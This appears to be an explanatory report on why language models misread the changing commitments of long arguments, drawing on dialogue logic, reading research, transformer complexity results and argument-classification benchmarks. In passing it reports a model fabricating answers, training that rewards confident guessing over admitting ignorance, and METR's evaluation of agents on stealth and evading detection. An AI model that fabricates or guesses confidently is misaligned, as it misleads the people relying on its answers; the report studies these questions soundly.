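# Why language models lose track of a long argument, and how this differs from errors in sentence-level reasoning

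## What following an argument across many pages requires

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. People now ask such models to summarise, review and criticise long pieces of writing, much of which is argument. The author of a long argument puts forward a thesis, supposes things in order to test them, answers objections, concedes some points, and may finish with a claim that differs from the opening one. This progression is the dialectic of the text. A reader who loses track of it can understand every sentence and still misreport what the author holds.

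### An invented essay and two wrong critiques

In an invented twelve-page essay on whether promises bind, the author writes on page 1, "A promise binds whoever made it, even when breaking it would do more good." On page 3 she turns to readers who think the rightness of an act depends only on its results, and writes, "Let us grant, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter." She reasons under that supposition for the next two pages, and on page 4 she writes, "Since only outcomes matter, a promise has no weight of its own." On page 5 she applies the supposition to a case. A woman promises a dying neighbour, with nobody else in the room, to give his savings to his brother. After he dies, a hospital could do slightly more good with the money, so if only outcomes matter, the woman ought to break her promise. The author finds this unacceptable and rejects the supposition that led to it.

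On page 8 the author considers an objection in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child on the way. She concedes that the promise does not bind in such a case and narrows her thesis. She now holds that promises bind, even when breaking them would do more good, unless keeping them would cost a life. On page 11 she concludes with this narrower thesis.

A commitment record is a running list of the claims in a text and the current status of each. A claim's status is whether the author, at that point in the text, asserts it, supposes it, grants it, reports it as someone else's view, rejects it, or has withdrawn it. The record for the promise essay follows.

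| Page | "Promises bind even when breaking them does more good" | "Only outcomes matter" | "The woman ought to break her word to the dead man" | "A promise does not bind when keeping it would cost a life" | "Promises bind unless keeping them would cost a life" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asserted | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | asserted | granted for argument's sake | – | – | – |
| 5 | asserted | rejected | derived, then rejected | – | – |
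| 8 | withdrawn in this form | rejected | rejected | conceded, and now part of the author's view | asserted |
| 11 | withdrawn in this form | rejected | rejected | part of the author's view | asserted as the conclusion |

Two critics can quote an essay accurately and still be wrong about it. One critic writes, "The author assumes only outcomes matter," and quotes page 4. The other writes, "The author ignores exceptions," and quotes page 1. The sentence on page 4 belongs to a supposition that the author introduces on page 3 and rejects on page 5, though nothing in the sentence itself shows this. The sentence on page 1 was her view when she wrote it, but she gives it up on page 8.

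A better critic might write that the drowning-child exception depends on an outcome, a death, so the author needs to explain why a life outweighs a promise while the needs of a hospital do not. She may have an answer, but the objection is to the essay as it stands on page 11. Because this objection uses nearly the same vocabulary as the outcomes critique, a judge who relied on vocabulary and accurate quotation would have trouble telling the good critique from the bad one.

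A local check is a judgment about whether one sentence or step follows from those next to it. For example, two or three sentences of page 5 are enough to show that if only outcomes matter and the hospital would do more good with the money, the woman ought to break her promise. Someone could pass every local check in the essay and still write either of the wrong critiques. Both critiques miss the essay's meso-level structure, which is the way passages bear on one another across pages. Page 5 cancels page 3, page 8 alters page 1, and page 11 rests on page 8. This structure lies between the single inference and the overall topic, the morality of promising, which both critiques identify correctly.

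Retrieval means finding and repeating a passage when someone asks about it, while integration means letting the passage change a judgment that depends on it. If asked whether the author discusses cases in which a life is at stake, the writer of the exceptions critique might well find page 8 and quote it correctly, which is retrieval. But he had not integrated that page into his judgment of the argument, or he would not have written the critique.

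The defender of promises who allows no exceptions is a stock figure in moral philosophy, so a reader who has met many such essays may expect another one. A preferred reading is an interpretation that a model adopts because it is familiar or expected, rather than because the text best supports it. Leaving the mistake in the exceptions critique uncorrected would also be serious, because the critique attacks the thesis itself. It therefore has high centrality, which is the degree to which a position depends on the point that a critique attacks.

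### Hamblin's commitment stores

The idea of keeping a score of commitments comes from the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. Hamblin thought that the formal logic of his day could not account for many of the traditional fallacies. A circular argument, for instance, can be valid. Seeing what is wrong with it requires knowing what the other party had already accepted, so Hamblin proposed studying logic inside dialogues with explicit rules. He called these dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes the definition of a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues".

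Course notes from McMaster University explain that some of the rules determine what a speaker may say next, given what the parties have said so far. Others govern the commitment stores, which record each speaker's commitments turn by turn. A statement adds an entry, and the locution "No commitment S" removes S. If a player holds both S and its negation, the other player can say "Resolve S", and the first must then give up one of the two. This last rule applies to the promise essay, where the claim on page 1 conflicts with the concession on page 8 and the author resolves the conflict by withdrawing the claim in its original form. A reader who kept both entries would make another wrong critique, that the author contradicts herself.

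In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, Mackenzie (2011) draws on his memories of Hamblin's seminar, which he joined in 1968, to argue that Hamblin studied fallacies as a starting point for a larger project. Hamblin wanted to explain what a statement or a question is by its role in a dialogue. Mackenzie quotes him as saying that whether an expression counts as one or the other "depends upon its place in a dialectical system". This bears on the sentence from page 4, "Since only outcomes matter, a promise has no weight of its own", which could appear unchanged in an essay by someone who believed it. A reader could not tell from the sentence alone which essay it came from.

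Mackenzie explains logical consequence in the same terms. Someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not then deny, or even question, that Socrates is mortal. But the speaker can take back one of the two premises and is then free to deny the conclusion. On pages 3 to 5 of the promise essay, the author follows this pattern by granting a premise, showing what anyone who keeps it must accept, and then taking it back.

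Hamblin preferred to discuss what a person has accepted rather than what they believe. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes Hamblin's commitment set as a reconstructed profile, or persona, of a speaker's beliefs, which others infer from what the speaker says and does. His example is the trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The same question is fair when put to a witness who has just admitted to cheating but a fallacy when put to anyone else, because only the witness's earlier record includes the admission. This external notion is useful here because an observer can compare a commitment record with a text without knowing what the author privately thought, and can compare a model's version of that record with the text without deciding whether models have beliefs.

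### What concessions and withdrawals do to the rest of a text

The commitments in Hamblin's stores can be of more than one kind. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, separates assertions from mere concessions. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a burden of proof and must defend the claim if challenged, while someone who merely concedes it only lets the other side use it in an argument. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, Olga asks why, and Peter asks whether she would agree that the almanac is right. She agrees, and Peter asks why she thinks so. His question is beside the point because Olga never put the almanac forward as something she would defend. Krabbe counts it as a subtle form of the straw man, the fallacy of attacking a position that the other party does not hold. The outcomes critique makes the same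 mistake about page 3.

A summary might report two passages with the verb "concedes" even though they leave the author with quite different obligations. On page 3 she grants a claim that she means to discard, which is close to Krabbe's mere concession, except that she plays both parties herself. On page 8 she concedes an exception in the everyday sense of admitting that an objector is right. From then on the exception is part of her own view, and a critic may fairly ask her to defend it.

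Krabbe also considers what happens when someone withdraws a reason. In another dialogue about the skating weather, Peter gives as his reason that, according to John, the almanac predicts it. When Olga doubts the almanac, Peter drops it and cites the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Krabbe suggests that this question, too, may count as a straw man, because John mattered only to the argument Peter has abandoned. To prevent such irrelevance, Krabbe proposes a rule that whoever withdraws a reason also withdraws the reasons that worked together with it and any reasons offered in its support. The same rule applies to any reasons given for those.

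A single withdrawal can change the status of several sentences, some of which the author never mentions again. Similarly, once the author drops a supposition, she no longer stands behind what she derived from it. She does not go back to page 4 to cross out "a promise has no weight of its own", so her readers have to remember to disregard it. The exceptions critique is also aimed at something withdrawn, as Olga's objection is when she asks about John, but here the author has withdrawn the original form of her thesis and not merely a reason for it.

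This theory leaves out a good deal, because it describes games with labelled moves and few moves in prose are labelled. Authors write "for the sake of argument" once and then omit it, or narrow a thesis by adding an adverb without comment. They also have commitments that they never state. Walton divides the commitment set into a light side of explicit commitments and a dark side of commitments that others can only surmise. His example is a conservative think tank that proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. Critics could reasonably ask how this fitted a conservative's general opposition to government bureaucracy, regardless of what the organisation had put on record. The objection about the drowning child likewise challenges the author on a principle she has not stated. A commitment record for a real text will therefore contain some entries that competent readers dispute,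 which matters for any experiment that marks a model's answers right or wrong.

### Freeman on essays as answers to absent critics

Hamblin and Krabbe wrote about two people taking turns, but an essay has one author. The philosopher James Freeman addressed this difference in *Dialectics and the Macrostructure of Arguments* (1991). Fisher (1992), in *Dialectics and the Macrostructure of Argument by James B. Freeman*, a long critical study of the book, reports Freeman's main contention that one can understand a written argument only as the product of a process of challenge and response. The writer of an argument imagines a rational critic, anticipates the critic's questions, and writes down the answers, usually without the questions.

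In the simplest case Freeman describes, someone makes an assertion, a challenger asks "Why?", and the reply becomes a premise. If the challenger asks "Why should I believe that premise?", the author must give a reason for it. "Why is that reason relevant?" calls for a second premise that works only together with the first, and "Can you give me another reason?" calls for independent support. The challenger may also ask what might prevent the conclusion from following. Freeman calls the answer a rebuttal, meaning a circumstance that would weaken the argument. The author can then give a counterrebuttal, showing that the circumstance does not hold or does no damage. In an example from Fisher's study, a man clutches his stomach and has blood on his hands, so he must be badly hurt. The rebuttal is that the blood could be ketchup and the man could be acting. The counterrebuttal is that the blood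 is real and someone has stabbed him.

The promise essay introduces the drowning child as a rebuttal. The author could still reply that the promise binds even here, or that the friend at lunch has tacitly released the promiser, and either reply would leave the thesis of page 1 intact. Instead, she accepts the rebuttal and changes her thesis. The paragraph that introduces the child might be identical in all three versions of the essay, so its effect on her position depends on what she writes afterwards.

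In his diagrams, Freeman also draws a box around reasoning that holds only under a supposition. Pages 3 to 5 would go in such a box, and the writer of the outcomes critique has taken a sentence from them without the supposition it depends on.

Fisher admires Freeman's book but finds its diagrams very complicated even for short arguments. He also complains that the arrow that usually means "gives some support to" means something close to the opposite when it runs from a counterrebuttal to a rebuttal. Freeman says that his questions link the structure of an argument to its evaluation, but he does not show this in examples, and most of the examples he does give are invented to illustrate a theoretical claim. The promise essay is open to the same complaint about invented examples. Fisher offers a two-paragraph argument about whether a town should build a bridge or a tunnel and admits that he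 cannot tell how Freeman would analyse it. Specialists disagree even about whether "she is clever" and "she has worked hard" are joint or separate reasons for expecting Mary to pass an examination. If experts differ over two paragraphs, a model's disagreement with one expert's diagram is weak evidence of failure. Status is safer to test, at least where the author has signalled it as plainly as in the promise essay.

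### Local and global coherence in human readers

Kintsch and van Dijk's *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978) describes a text at two levels. The microstructure consists of individual propositions and the relations between them. The macrostructure is the gist, a smaller set of propositions that characterise the text as a whole. They hold that a coherent text needs a topic that connects its propositions, in addition to local links between them. Freeman uses both terms differently, with microstructure meaning the logical form inside a sentence and macrostructure meaning the pattern of support among sentences.

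In their model, the reader works in cycles, taking in a few propositions at a time and keeping a small number of them in a short-term buffer. Each new group has to connect with what is in the buffer, usually by mentioning the same thing, so a proposition relating A to B connects with one relating B to C. If nothing connects, the reader searches memory, or rereads, for an earlier proposition that will make the link. If that fails too, the reader infers one. These searches and inferences take a lot of effort, and they are much of what makes a text hard to read.

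In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, the reader goes back only when a local link is missing. This implies, though they do not say so, that a reader can lose track of a change in a claim's status without meeting the kind of break that would send them back to look for it. In the promise essay, "only outcomes matter" on page 3 is followed by "since only outcomes matter" on page 4, and the link holds equally well for a reader who has forgotten that the author merely granted the claim. There is no gap on page 11 either, because it discusses promises after several pages about promises.

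Readers form the gist by rules that delete details, replace several propositions with a more general one, or replace them with a single fact of which they are normal parts, as "eating in a restaurant" can stand in for ordering and paying. A fair gist of the promise essay is that the author defends promises against the view that only outcomes matter. This is correct, but a reader could hold it while believing the exceptions critique. Kintsch and van Dijk forbid deleting any proposition needed to interpret a later one, which should keep the drowning child from being deleted. But in their model, relevance depends on a schema, a representation of the reader's goals and the type of text. A reader with the schema "defence of promises without exceptions" may well treat the child as a detail. In *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), the same two researchers still distinguished local from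 global coherence but replaced fixed rules with flexible strategies, by which readers form early guesses and revise them as they go.

Kintsch and van Dijk also cite earlier work in which people recalled the first or superordinate proposition of a connected sequence two or three times more often than the others. That finding concerns short sequences, not twelve-page essays, but it would not be surprising if human readers also remembered page 1 of the promise essay better than page 8. Seminar participants and journal reviewers often complain that an author ignores exceptions that the text does discuss. A comparison of models with an ideal reader should therefore not be mistaken for a comparison with people.

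### How a language model reads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In the dominant design, the transformer, many layers refine these lists. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the central mechanism, attention, by which each layer updates each token with a weighted combination of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The model learns mainly by estimating how probable each token is given the tokens before it, often over trillions of words. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers then turns it into an assistant. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once.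 Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, called chain of thought. Since a model produces text one token at a time and feeds each token back in, what it writes early can guide what it writes later, and it could in principle write itself a commitment record before it offers a critique.

Twelve pages come to perhaps eight thousand tokens, a small part of the context window of any leading model today. A model therefore doesn't need the small buffer in Kintsch and van Dijk's account of human reading, and page 8 is still available when it makes a judgment about page 1. If it nevertheless writes that the author ignores exceptions, the passage discussing them was in the window but had too little effect on the answer. The difference between retrieval and integration therefore matters for models, because a test that only requires finding the passage cannot detect this failure.

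The mechanism alone does not show that models must fail at this. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Models do track some relations across intervening words. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model that relied on the nearest noun would continue with "is", but many experiments show that modern models are sensitive to the grammatical structure that calls for "are". When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, the model became worse at agreement, so it had been using that information. Agreement is an easier case than a long argument because it holds within a sentence, occurs everywhere in the training text, and never changes halfway through.

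Good results need careful interpretation too. Millière and Buckner apply the old distinction in cognitive science between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A model could label page 3 correctly just because "for the sake of argument" is a common phrase with a regular meaning. Page 4 is the fairer test because the phrase doesn't appear there. A wrong answer may also come from an awkward question or some other obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

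### The claim and its two rivals

This report examines the claim that language models are worse at following changes in the status of statements across a long argument than at making local checks, that the length of the text does not fully explain the difference, and that when models go wrong they often settle on a preferred reading. The comparison is between two abilities of the same model, so the claim could be true even if models are very good at both and outdo most human readers.

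One rival explanation is that models do everything somewhat worse when they have more text to deal with, and that mistakes about concessions are just one example. The other is that the weakness is disappearing as models improve. People who hold this view can accept that older models misread arguments in the way described, but think the newest ones do so less or no longer do so. Both explanations could be true, since a general difficulty with length might also be disappearing.

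Variations on the promise essay could help distinguish these explanations. One variation adds ten pages on the history of contract law that don't change the status of anything in the argument. If length is the whole trouble, a model should then do worse on local checks, on retrieval and on questions about what the author holds, by roughly similar amounts. Another variation keeps the essay at twelve pages, but the author opens two more suppositions and withdraws a second claim. The length explanation predicts no particular damage here, while this report's claim predicts that answers about the author's position will get worse and local checks on the same pages will stay about as good as before. Putting the same questions to successive generations of models would test the other rival explanation by showing whether the difference shrinks.

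The direction of the errors is also evidence, because length alone doesn't explain why mistakes would lean towards the familiar. A model's expectations are causing some of its errors if it misreads the promise essay as a defence of promises without exceptions, and also misreads a matching essay whose author starts from the familiar view and moves away from it, but correctly reads a third whose author moves towards that view.

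Even a clean result of this kind would need a control, because questions about status may be harder than local checks for any reader. Human readers should answer the same questions about the same pages, and the local checks should include difficult ones. No single study appears to combine all of this. Researchers have varied text length, the amount of context, the familiarity of the correct reading and the generation of the model, but mostly one at a time, and often with texts that are not arguments.

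## Theoretical reasons to expect a limit

Experiments on whole arguments are scarce, so predictions about how well a model can follow an entire essay in its context window rest partly on theory. The arguments for a limit are based on the fixed number of steps in a model's computation, the accumulation of small errors, models' tendency to favor familiar readings, and what training rewards. If limited computation or accumulating errors were the whole obstacle, models should also fail at long mathematical proofs, but in 2026 they have produced some very long ones.

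### Tracking state through a fixed number of layers

In computer science, state tracking means keeping a record up to date as a sequence of changes comes in. An example is keeping track of five cups in a row while following a list of instructions that each rearrange them. Each instruction is easy to carry out, but a cup's final position depends on all of the instructions and their order. A commitment record is a state in this sense, and the author's grants, concessions and withdrawals are the changes.

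A person would carry out the instructions one at a time, but a transformer takes in the whole list at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 32 or 80, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a network, given realistic limits on the precision of its internal numbers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that each count their inputs and compare the count with a threshold, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Following the cups through a list of any length is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Complexity theorists conjecture that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer that answers immediately can follow the cups through every list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023),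 in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, draw the same conclusion about simulating finite-state machines in general. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Chain of thought changes this because the model can write down the position of the cups after each instruction and read it back. The 2023 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal relates the power gained to the number of steps written. The model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, including one that tracks the cups. The equivalent for an essay would be to write an updated line of the commitment record after each passage that changes it. METR's *Progress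 Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says these models cannot carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought.

More layers help too, and surprisingly few are enough. Two rearrangements in a row amount to one rearrangement, so a network can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and a thousand take ten. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used this idea to prove that, for any finite-state machine, some transformer with d layers gives the right answer on every input of up to 2^((d − 9)/4) + 1 symbols. This is about 54 symbols for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80, though the paper's introduction gives figures twice as high.

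Suitable weights are guaranteed to exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, the same researchers trained small transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects and measured how far into a sequence accuracy stayed at 95% or more. Their fitted line puts this length at about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Widening a six-layer network helped much less, adding only about seven rearrangements per doubling of width.

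A twenty-page essay comes to perhaps 13,000 tokens, well within the guarantee for 80 layers. It exceeds the guarantee for 32 layers if every token counts as an instruction, but most sentences in an essay don't change the record. An essay with 20 changes of status has 20 instructions, provided that the model can use some of its layers to recognise them. The impossibility result concerns inputs that grow without bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that transformers might easily solve the same problems when the input is short. In practice, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that the performance of seven models from early 2025 held roughly steady on novels of up to 64,000 tokens.

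Essays are also easier to track than cups in one respect. When the writer of the promise essay withdraws her original thesis on page 8, a reader only has to find the latest passage that bears on it. Krabbe's rule about withdrawn reasons is more demanding, because the reader must work out which other claims depended on the withdrawn one, perhaps through several steps. This amounts to checking whether a path connects two points in a network, which transformers of fixed depth also cannot do if the network can be arbitrarily large and another standard conjecture holds. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can do this for networks of limited size, up to 64 points with 32 layers if the model has enough blank tokens to work on. Few essays contain longer chains of support. The theorems give a good reason to let a model write out a commitment record before it criticises anything, but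 they do not explain why it would misread the promise essay.

### Small errors over many changes

Suppose that an essay changes the status of its claims 20 times and that a model tracks each change correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A model that looks nearly perfect on single changes would therefore make at least one mistake in almost half of such essays.

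The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so a mistake about one change makes mistakes about the others neither more nor less likely. Without this assumption, 97% accuracy on each change could leave anywhere from 40% to 97% of readings flawless. The figure is 40% if no reading contains more than one mistake, since the 20 chances of 3% then add up to 60% of readings. It is 97% if all the mistakes fall in the same few readings. In real arguments mistakes probably cluster, which makes flawless readings more common and puts more mistakes in the flawed ones. For example, a reader who takes the supposition on page 3 of the promise essay for an assertion will also get page 4 wrong, and may be puzzled by page 5.

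A critic also rarely needs the entire record. If the claim being criticized changed status three times, the chance of getting all three changes right is 91%, even if errors are independent.

Rereading further weakens the argument for a limit. The calculation assumes that the model reads each step once and passes it on, but the earlier text remains in the context window, and a model with a chain of thought can go back to it. If a second look corrects half of the mistakes and introduces none, the chance of a flawless record rises from 54% to 74%. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance rises to 94%. METR reports that agents, models that act over many steps with access to tools, complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify. Some correction of this kind must happen in such projects, because with an uncorrected error rate of 3% per step,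 a project of a thousand dependent steps would succeed less than once in ten trillion attempts.

When an agent writes software, a failed test shows that there is a mistake and often roughly where it is. An essay has no equivalent test, and rereading it helps only if the model makes mistakes in different places the second time. A model that misread page 8 because it expected the essay to defend keeping promises without exception may well misread it again for the same reason.

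### The pull of a familiar reading

In a subtler version of the promise essay, the author never announces that she is narrowing her thesis. On page 8 she writes that promises "ordinarily" bind, and on page 11 she mentions in passing a man who was right to break one. A reader who has seen many essays arguing that promises bind without exception starts with odds of 95 to 5 that this is another. In this example, each passage is five times as likely to come from an author who allows exceptions as from one who does not.

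Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. After one passage the odds are 95 to 25, so the probability that the author allows exceptions is about 21%. After two passages the odds are 95 to 125, and the probability is about 57%. The table also includes a reader with a stronger initial expectation.

| Passages integrated | Probability of the unusual reading, starting from 95 to 5 against | Starting from 99 to 1 against |
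|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 5% |
| 2 | 57% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 56% |

A reader who integrates only one of the two passages therefore keeps the familiar reading, which is more likely given that passage alone. The reader may still be able to quote the other passage on request. Giving both passages too little weight has the same effect as missing one. If each counts for about 2.2 to one instead of five to one, the reader again ends up at 21%. Rereading doesn't help if the same passage gets the same small weight every time.

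Length plays only an indirect part in this argument, unlike in the previous two. A longer text may scatter the evidence so that a reader takes in less of it at once, but a reader could still settle on the familiar reading in a single page of text. If the argument is right, the preference for familiar readings should cause the most mistakes where authors change their minds quietly, because an open statement such as "I withdraw what I said on page 1" might favour the narrower thesis by 100 to one, which would raise its probability from 5% to 84% in a single step.

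The numbers are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the second passage is as informative after the first as it would have been alone. If page 11 only repeats the "ordinarily" of page 8, it adds much less. Models do, however, show tendencies consistent with this explanation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier work, reports that models often stick to learned patterns when the context has shifted and favour information that fits their prior assumptions. It also describes anchoring, in which early material has a disproportionate influence, and interference, in which earlier information disrupts the retrieval of later updates much more than it does in people.

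In the promise essay, these tendencies would all favour page 1, which is familiar and comes first. Other essays or this essay's opening could lead a critic to ignore page 8, and the mistake would look the same either way. The survey covers work from 2025 and earlier, and a tendency found across many kinds of task may not be strong enough in a current model to outweigh an explicit concession.

### What training can reward

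After learning to predict text, leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training makes whatever led to rewarded answers more likely. Grading is easy when a calculation has one correct result or software either passes or fails its tests. Developers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can grade the objection that the promise essay needs to explain why a life outweighs a promise while the needs of a hospital do not. Experts can grade it, but they are slow and may disagree.

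An essay on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, argues that this kind of training may make a model worse at philosophy, so a version saved partway through could be better than the finished one. Graders usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. A model that learns to guess may also give a definite answer to a question that is confused or has no settled answer. Training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces, so a model acting as a critic would consider fewer readings of a difficult passage before choosing one.

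The evidence that this training causes harm is indirect. The blog essay cites OpenAI's 2025 model o3, which fabricated answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. It also cites findings that, given many attempts at each problem, some models solve more mathematics and coding problems before this training than after it, though other researchers dispute this. All these questions have known answers, so the results are weak evidence about interpretation. The essay also notes that the training teaches models to hold a long argument together and check its steps, and that it may make some ideas less likely without removing them. Its author knows of no evaluation that compares successive versions of a model on philosophical work.

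The more modest claim that interpretation improves more slowly than skills that are easy to test is easier to defend, but even this has exceptions. Ordinary text prediction gives some reward for following an argument, because a model that has understood page 8 of the promise essay will predict page 11 better. The reward is weak, since a reader who had missed the concession could predict most of the words on page 11 equally well. Developers could also generate essays with a record of where each claim is granted or withdrawn, then use a program to grade answers to questions about each claim's status.

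This would work for clearly signalled changes but leave out the judgments that make a critique valuable, such as whether an objection is important or what an author must be assuming. Having another model do the grading instead would, according to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, pull the trained model towards whatever the judge already believes. If the judge wrongly assumes that defenders of promise-keeping allow no exceptions, it will reward critiques that make the same mistake, and training will reinforce that misreading.

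### The long proofs of 2026

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces are topologically the same if a reversible continuous map connects them, and smoothly equivalent if the map and its inverse are also smooth (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). One sphere that is topologically the same as the standard one but not smoothly equivalent to it refutes the conjecture. OpenAI released a proof that such a sphere exists, written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and the checker accepted it with no steps left out. The six accompanying papers run to about 465 pages, according to a Chinese news report (杨, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*,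 2026).

Long proofs are hard to follow for many of the same reasons as the promise essay. Mathematicians suppose that something exists, derive consequences over many pages, and reject the supposition when the consequences turn out to be impossible. A result halfway through may hold only under an assumption made much earlier. A system that can produce a correct proof of this kind can clearly reason at length while keeping track of its assumptions, so neither a fixed number of layers nor the accumulation of small errors can be a general barrier. This is strong evidence against the view that models must lose track of any sufficiently complicated argument.

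Results from Lean proofs are weaker evidence about reading essays, because Lean itself tracks assumptions and checks steps. At each point in a proof, it keeps a list of the assumptions in force, which is close to a commitment record, and it rejects any step that uses an assumption outside the part of the proof where it holds. This also lets a developer discard any number of failed attempts automatically, whereas someone who asks a model for twenty critiques of the promise essay has no such way of finding the best one. A reader also has to work out what an essay's author assumed, while someone writing a proof chooses their own assumptions.

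Lean, the proof checker, covers only part of the Poincaré release. The Lean proof rests on counting monopoles, whereas the lead paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish the new spheres. Morrison (2026), a former research mathematician who helped to develop the tools that the lead paper uses, was delighted by the paper but noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that its approach has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison was joking, but also began organising a Lean version. Specialists must read and judge the papers for the parts that Lean does not cover, such as the claim that there are infinitely many of these spheres. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities will. The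 time that specialists need for this reading is a plausible example, but it limits how fast people can check a model's work, not how well a model interprets a text.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. It found that agents succeeded on software projects that are easy to verify, but performed significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary. Anticipating an adversary partly resembles Freeman's account of argument, in which a writer imagines a critic's questions. However, evading detection is very different from understanding a concession, and METR did not test how well agents read essays.

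The proofs show that the best systems can reason at length, but they don't establish that models have difficulty with interpretation that can't be verified. Finding that difficulty would take tests of interpretation, such as the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well models judge critiques. A program can check a formal proof, and the proof also makes the status of every claim explicit, so the tests would have to separate the effects of these two features. Labelling each move in the promise essay as a supposition, concession or withdrawal would make the status of its claims explicit, while leaving the quality of a critique as hard to check as before. If a model went wrong on the plain essay but not on the labelled one, its difficulty would be in noticing changes that the author doesn't mark. If it still attacked claims labelled as withdrawn, the cause would have to be something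 else, perhaps a tendency to fall back on a familiar reading.

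## Tests of argument structure within sentences and paragraphs

The claim that models lose track of long arguments depends partly on how well they read short passages, since it compares the two abilities. Researchers usually test the reading of short passages by asking a model what a sentence argues for, how two neighbouring passages are related, or which sentence belongs in a gap. The newest model in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so today's best systems may do better.

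### Sentences for and against a thesis

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from small versions of Meta's Llama to GPT-5.2, on two collections of arguments. The UKP corpus has more than 25,000 sentences from online comments on eight controversial topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms. The model sees one sentence at a time and classifies it as an argument for the thesis, an argument against it, or no argument. The Args.me corpus pairs arguments from debate websites with the thesis they address, and the model labels each one only "for" or "against".

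Averaged over four wordings of the question, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of the UKP sentences and 91.9% of the Args.me arguments. Guessing would give 33% and 50%. When the researchers combined the four answers by vote, GPT-5.2's agreement rose to 80.4% and 92.4%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 82.1% on UKP. Some of the mistakes therefore came from the phrasing of the question.

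Pietroń and colleagues also sorted the UKP errors of three of the best models by type. The largest group, about 6,876 errors, involved sentences with a contrast marker such as "but" or "although". About 1,291 more involved inference markers such as "because" or "therefore". The researchers explain the first group by saying that models often take the writer's stance from the opening clause and give too little weight to the conclusion after "but". A model that does this mistakes a concession for the writer's own view. The outcomes critique of the promise essay contains the same mistake, but here it occurs within a single sentence.

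The counts are weaker evidence for this explanation than they look. In 4,342 of the contrast errors (63%), the model found an argument in a sentence where the annotators had found none, which is a different mistake from choosing the wrong clause. "But" is also a very common word, so testing whether it makes a sentence harder to classify would require the number of sentences containing it that the models classified correctly.

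The researchers' example is puzzling. A commenter writes that "we are strong supporters of the second amendment" but that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. gpt-oss-120b answered that this was not an argument. If it had relied on the first clause alone, it should have classified the comment as opposing stricter gun laws. Judging by the error code printed with the example, the annotators had also labelled the sentence as opposing stricter laws, while Pietroń and colleagues read it as supporting them, so either the code or the label is probably wrong.

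Their example of an inference error, from the abortion debate, is clearer. A commenter asks, "Should we ban birth control altogether then since we'd be killing a 'human'?" The commenter borrows an opponent's premise to draw a conclusion the opponent would find absurd. Pages 3 to 5 of the promise essay follow the same pattern, but this question takes only thirteen words and omits the phrase "for the sake of argument". A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrongly classified the question as an argument against abortion.

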